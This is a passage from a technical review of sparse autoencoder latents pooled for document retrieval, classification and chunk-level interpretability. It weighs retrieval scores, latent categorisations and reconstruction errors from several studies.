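Researchers can test pooled latents on document search, where the relevant documents are already known. Search systems often use a dense retriever, a language model trained to give similar vectors to a query and the documents that answer it. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) froze three such retrievers and trained TopK SAEs on their final-layer token vectors. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token, and was trained on general web text without any search data.

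To represent a query or document, they summed each latent's activations and took the square root. They then ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula for word counts, using latents in place of words:

score(q, d) = Σ_j w_j(q) · IDF_j · w_j(d)(k₁ + 1) / (w_j(d) + k₁K_d)

IDF_j = log[(N − n_j + 0.5)/(n_j + 0.5)]

Here w_j is the pooled value of latent j, N is the number of documents, and n_j is the number that contain the latent. K_d is larger for longer documents.

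BM25 corrects the main biases of summing. IDF_j is about 4.6 for a latent found in 1% of documents but only 0.4 for one found in 40%, so a latent for "the" adds little to the score. Repetition has diminishing returns. With the default k₁ of 8 and a document of average length, a fourfold increase in w_j(d) from 2 to 8 raises the fraction only 2.5-fold, from 1.8 to 4.5. K_d adjusts for document length. When Clavié and colleagues replaced BM25 with a plain dot product, the average score on five datasets fell from 0.582 to 0.381. Max pooling was consistently slightly worse than summing.

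The main results are averages over 15 search datasets. The measure, nDCG@10, is 1 if the ten top results are in the best possible order:

| Model | Its own scoring | BM25 on its latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, not trained for search | not reported | 0.245 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. The latents clearly improved Contriever, an older retriever. The small gain for Nomic depends on tuning BM25 separately for each dataset. Without tuning, the latents averaged 0.527 on 14 of the datasets, compared with 0.530 for Nomic's own scoring. GTE-ModernColBERT already compares the vectors of individual tokens, and its own scoring did better than the latents.

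The BERT result is the most relevant to ordinary language models. Counting BERT's latents worked much worse than counting words, so an SAE does not automatically turn a language model's activations into a good index of content. The other latents seem to have been useful mostly because the retriever was trained for search.

### Do these latents behave like words or meanings?

The latents have roughly the same frequency pattern as words, with a few very common and many rare. This helps explain why BM25 suits them, but it isn't evidence that they represent words, since topics could have the same pattern.

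Clavié and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro sort all the latents into three classes. About a third were lexical, such as one that fired on "bridge" in the names of several bridges. More than half were broadly topical, such as one for archaeology that fired on "prehistoric times" and "ancient Egyptians". Only 10% were narrowly semantic, such as one that fired on "buy", "bought" and "purchase".

The paper describes about two thirds of the latents as primarily semantic. But a topical latent identifies a passage's subject, not what the passage claims about it, and only the narrowly semantic 10% resemble the content latent in the "bank" example. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. A latent for "footballer", "striker" and "highest-paid player" counted as narrowly semantic, although it could just as well be topical. Human reviewers agreed with Gemini on all 500 latents they checked, which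 is surprising when the boundaries are this unclear. The reviewers may have seen Gemini's answers first.

Results on LIMIT, a test designed to expose the limits of single-vector retrievers, show that the latents retain a lot of word information. Contriever found 2.7% of the correct documents in its top 20 with its own scoring and 51% with the latents. BM25 applied to words found 95%. Because matching words is enough to do well on this test, the improvement is better evidence that the latents act like words than that they capture meaning.

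Latent Terms did worse than SPLADE, another search system, on an argument-mining dataset. Clavié and colleagues attribute this to the importance of shared words in that dataset. Their explanation seems doubtful, because BM25 on words scored only 0.399 there, below the latents of all three retrievers.

### Replacing a search vocabulary with latents

SPLADE gives each passage a weight for every token in its vocabulary, including related words that don't appear in the passage. Zong and colleagues replaced that vocabulary with 65,536 latents from a TopK SAE trained on DistilBERT, a small language model. They discarded the decoder, max-pooled the latents and fine-tuned the whole encoder for search.

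With at most eight active entries per token, three vocabularies performed as follows:

| Vocabulary | MS MARCO | LoTTE | Entries shared by a query and a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 37.5 | 69.4 | 0.67 |
| Random directions | 36.8 | 68.2 | 1.16 |
| SAE latents | 37.6 | 68.8 | 0.66 |

The first two columns give scores on two search collections, where higher is better. The last column estimates how much computation a search takes, so lower is better.

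Zong and colleagues emphasise that the latents need less than half as many shared entries as their standard SPLADE model, which needs 1.47. However, ordinary tokens become just as efficient under the same limit of eight. Random directions also reach nearly the same search quality after fine-tuning, though less efficiently. SAE training is therefore a useful starting point, but good search results are weak evidence that the original latents represented meanings.

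### Identity, synonymy and polysemy

The comparison of tokens and latents by Zong and colleagues gives a more direct view of what the fine-tuned latents represent. Invented counts show how its two conditional probabilities sort pairs into the three classes:

| Pair | With word | With latent | With both | P(latent \| word) | P(word \| latent) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "canada" and its latent | 100 | 110 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | identity |
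| "soup" and a cuisine latent | 100 | 600 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.15 | synonymy |
| "bank" and a finance latent | 300 | 110 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.82 | polysemy |

Pairs with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 belong to no class. Before applying these limits, Zong and colleagues removed very rare words and latents, pairs with either probability below 0.1, and pairs that could easily have occurred together by chance.

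Among the real pairs, "york" is another example of identity. One synonymy latent covers "moon", "planet" and "astronaut", while another covers years from 1870 to 1885. The method counts a word as present whenever SPLADE gives it a positive weight, so it could count "pepper" as present in a passage about soup that never mentions it. This would make a latent appear to cover more words than it does.

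For "spring", one latent covers the season, and another covers both the town of Bonita Springs and box springs in mattresses, which share a plural word form but not a meaning. Two other latents cover cooking methods and have nearly the same list of words, so someone who selected only one could miss relevant passages. Zong and colleagues don't say how many pairs are in each class, so it is unclear which examples are typical.

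They also trained a version on seven languages and compared translations of the same documents. On average, the translations shared 11.5 of 163 active latents, compared with 8.6 of 180 for ordinary tokens. This overlap is less discouraging than it looks if a latent had to be active in all seven languages to count as shared, because a latent with an independent 64% chance of staying active in each of the other six languages would be active in all of them only 7% of the time.

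### What a successful search or classification proves

Good search results show that the latents together contain the information needed to match queries with documents, but not that any single latent represents the concept in question. Word identity alone can give respectable results, since BM25 on words slightly outperformed Contriever's own scoring across the 15 datasets. A dictionary of pure token latents could probably do about as well, even though it would partly match an article about a river bank to a query about bank loans.

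Classification has the same weakness, and SAEs with random decoder directions also score well on probing tests. Results also depend on which classifier the SAE is compared with. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies, including one that found SAE classifiers better than classifiers using only the model's last-token vector. In another, the apparent advantage of pooled SAE latents shrank when the competing classifier could also combine information from all the tokens, so part of the benefit can come from pooling rather than from the SAE.

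Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that a useful feature need not reflect how the original model works. They mention LangSAE, which improves multilingual search by removing language information from pooled vectors. Such a system can be useful without showing what any individual latent means.

Reading the labels directly is a stricter use of latents. Jiang and colleagues compared groups of texts that differed in a known way and checked the labels of the five latents whose frequencies differed most. On a scale where 1 means the same as the true difference and 0.5 means related, the labels averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of writing. Some labels were indirect, such as "Q/A transition points in educational content" for an organised tone. However, labels can't be reliable for context-binding latents if the meaning of those latents changes from text to text.

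### Training on chunks of text

Pooling can only combine what the token-level latents already separate. Chunk-level SAEs, which Wang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, instead learn from averages over longer spans. They take pairs of neighbouring, non-overlapping chunks of 32 to 512 tokens from the same document. The language model reads each chunk separately and restarts the position numbers, so a chunk's latents can't depend on its place in the document, but they also can't use earlier context.

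If μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of the two chunks, the three designs are:

- Mean-Chunk reconstructs μ_A from μ_A.
- Cross-Chunk predicts μ_B from μ_A, and μ_A from μ_B.
- Joint-Chunk does both, using only half of its latents for the neighbour.

All three use 65,536 latents with an average of 128 active per chunk. The token-level SAEs have the same limit for every token.

A simple model explains why averaging should favour topics. Suppose each token's activation is c + e_t, where c is shared by the whole chunk and e_t is specific to the token. The average over L tokens is

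μ = c + (1/L) Σ e_t

If the e_t are unrelated and equally long, averaging divides the squared length of the token part by L and leaves c unchanged. The contribution of frequent words shrinks less because their vectors repeat. The contribution of language and style doesn't shrink at all if they stay the same throughout the chunk, and Cross-Chunk also rewards encoding them when they help predict the neighbouring chunk.

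### How reliable are the chunk-level latents?

A latent passes the test only if the examples that activate it share a concept and no surface rule is enough to explain them. With Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of latents passed, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

A second test measured whether a language model could use a latent's label to tell four 128-token contexts where the latent was active from four where it was inactive. Chunk-level SAEs did better, but the procedure favors them because the model that wrote the labels was told not to look for a trigger token. A latent for the word "bank" might therefore get a misleading topical label.

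Wang and colleagues also measured persistence:

lift = P(active in both neighbouring chunks) − P(active in both of two unrelated chunks)

A latent active throughout 10% of documents and inactive in the rest would score 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Cross-Chunk had the highest average score, although a latent can persist without representing content.

The retrieval test measured how often each SAE ranked the second chunk from a document in the top five of 749 candidates of equal length. The two chunks from a document could share at most 10% of their combined vocabulary. Cross-Chunk succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE and about 0.7% for guessing. This is good evidence that Cross-Chunk captures more than shared wording. However, two chunks with 60 distinct words each could still share ten, including a name, and Cross-Chunk's training closely resembles the test.

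Cross-Chunk's advantage in classification was smaller. When each new scientific paper was assigned the most common subject among its ten nearest neighbours, accuracy was 77.4% for Cross-Chunk and 74.5% for BatchTopK.

The large gap in detecting a change of plan should be interpreted more cautiously. The rewritten passages avoided a list of words that activated the token-level latents, but Wang and colleagues made no equivalent list for the chunk-level latents. Mean-Chunk's 66% is still a success on passages without the usual cues, but the comparison with under 5% probably exaggerates its advantage.

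Their combined reasoning score averages how often a detector fires on reasoning without cue words and how often it ignores cue words without reasoning. A detector that never fired would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. Chunk-level training therefore helps, but these latents are still far from reliable detectors of reasoning.

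### What averaging loses

Averaging over tokens removes word-level noise, but it also weakens content that appears in only one place. In a 128-token report about a committee, the topic may contribute to every token, while only one word conveys that the committee rejected the budget. If both are equally strong where they occur, the rejection is 1/128 as strong as the topic in the average and may not activate any latent.

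Der and colleagues measured the loss of detail in SAEs trained on averages over whole conversation turns. An error of 1 is what one would get by predicting a vector of zeros:

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Trained on single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Trained on both | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The SAE trained on averaged activations is useless for reconstructing those of individual tokens. Applying a token-level SAE to averaged activations produces a smaller but still substantial mismatch, which is a reason to be careful with studies that do this.

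The turn-level latents can, however, describe a text more fully. For a 351-token outline about car safety, they included latents for automotive advice and regulatory compliance. The top 128 token-level latents, ranked by sum, included neither, but did include one for the word "design". Another turn wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. Its turn-level latents included one labelled as incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the token-level ones covered only numbers and calculation. That latent might respond to puzzles that models usually get wrong rather than to the error itself, which could be tested with a correct answer to the same puzzle. Der and colleagues chose these examples because the contrast was clear.

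The SAE trained on both kinds of input reconstructs each almost as well as SAEs trained on only one kind, so a single dictionary can represent both local detail and the whole turn. Its latents also picked up the incorrect answer. For the car-safety outline, they included safety and engineering but missed the automotive topic.
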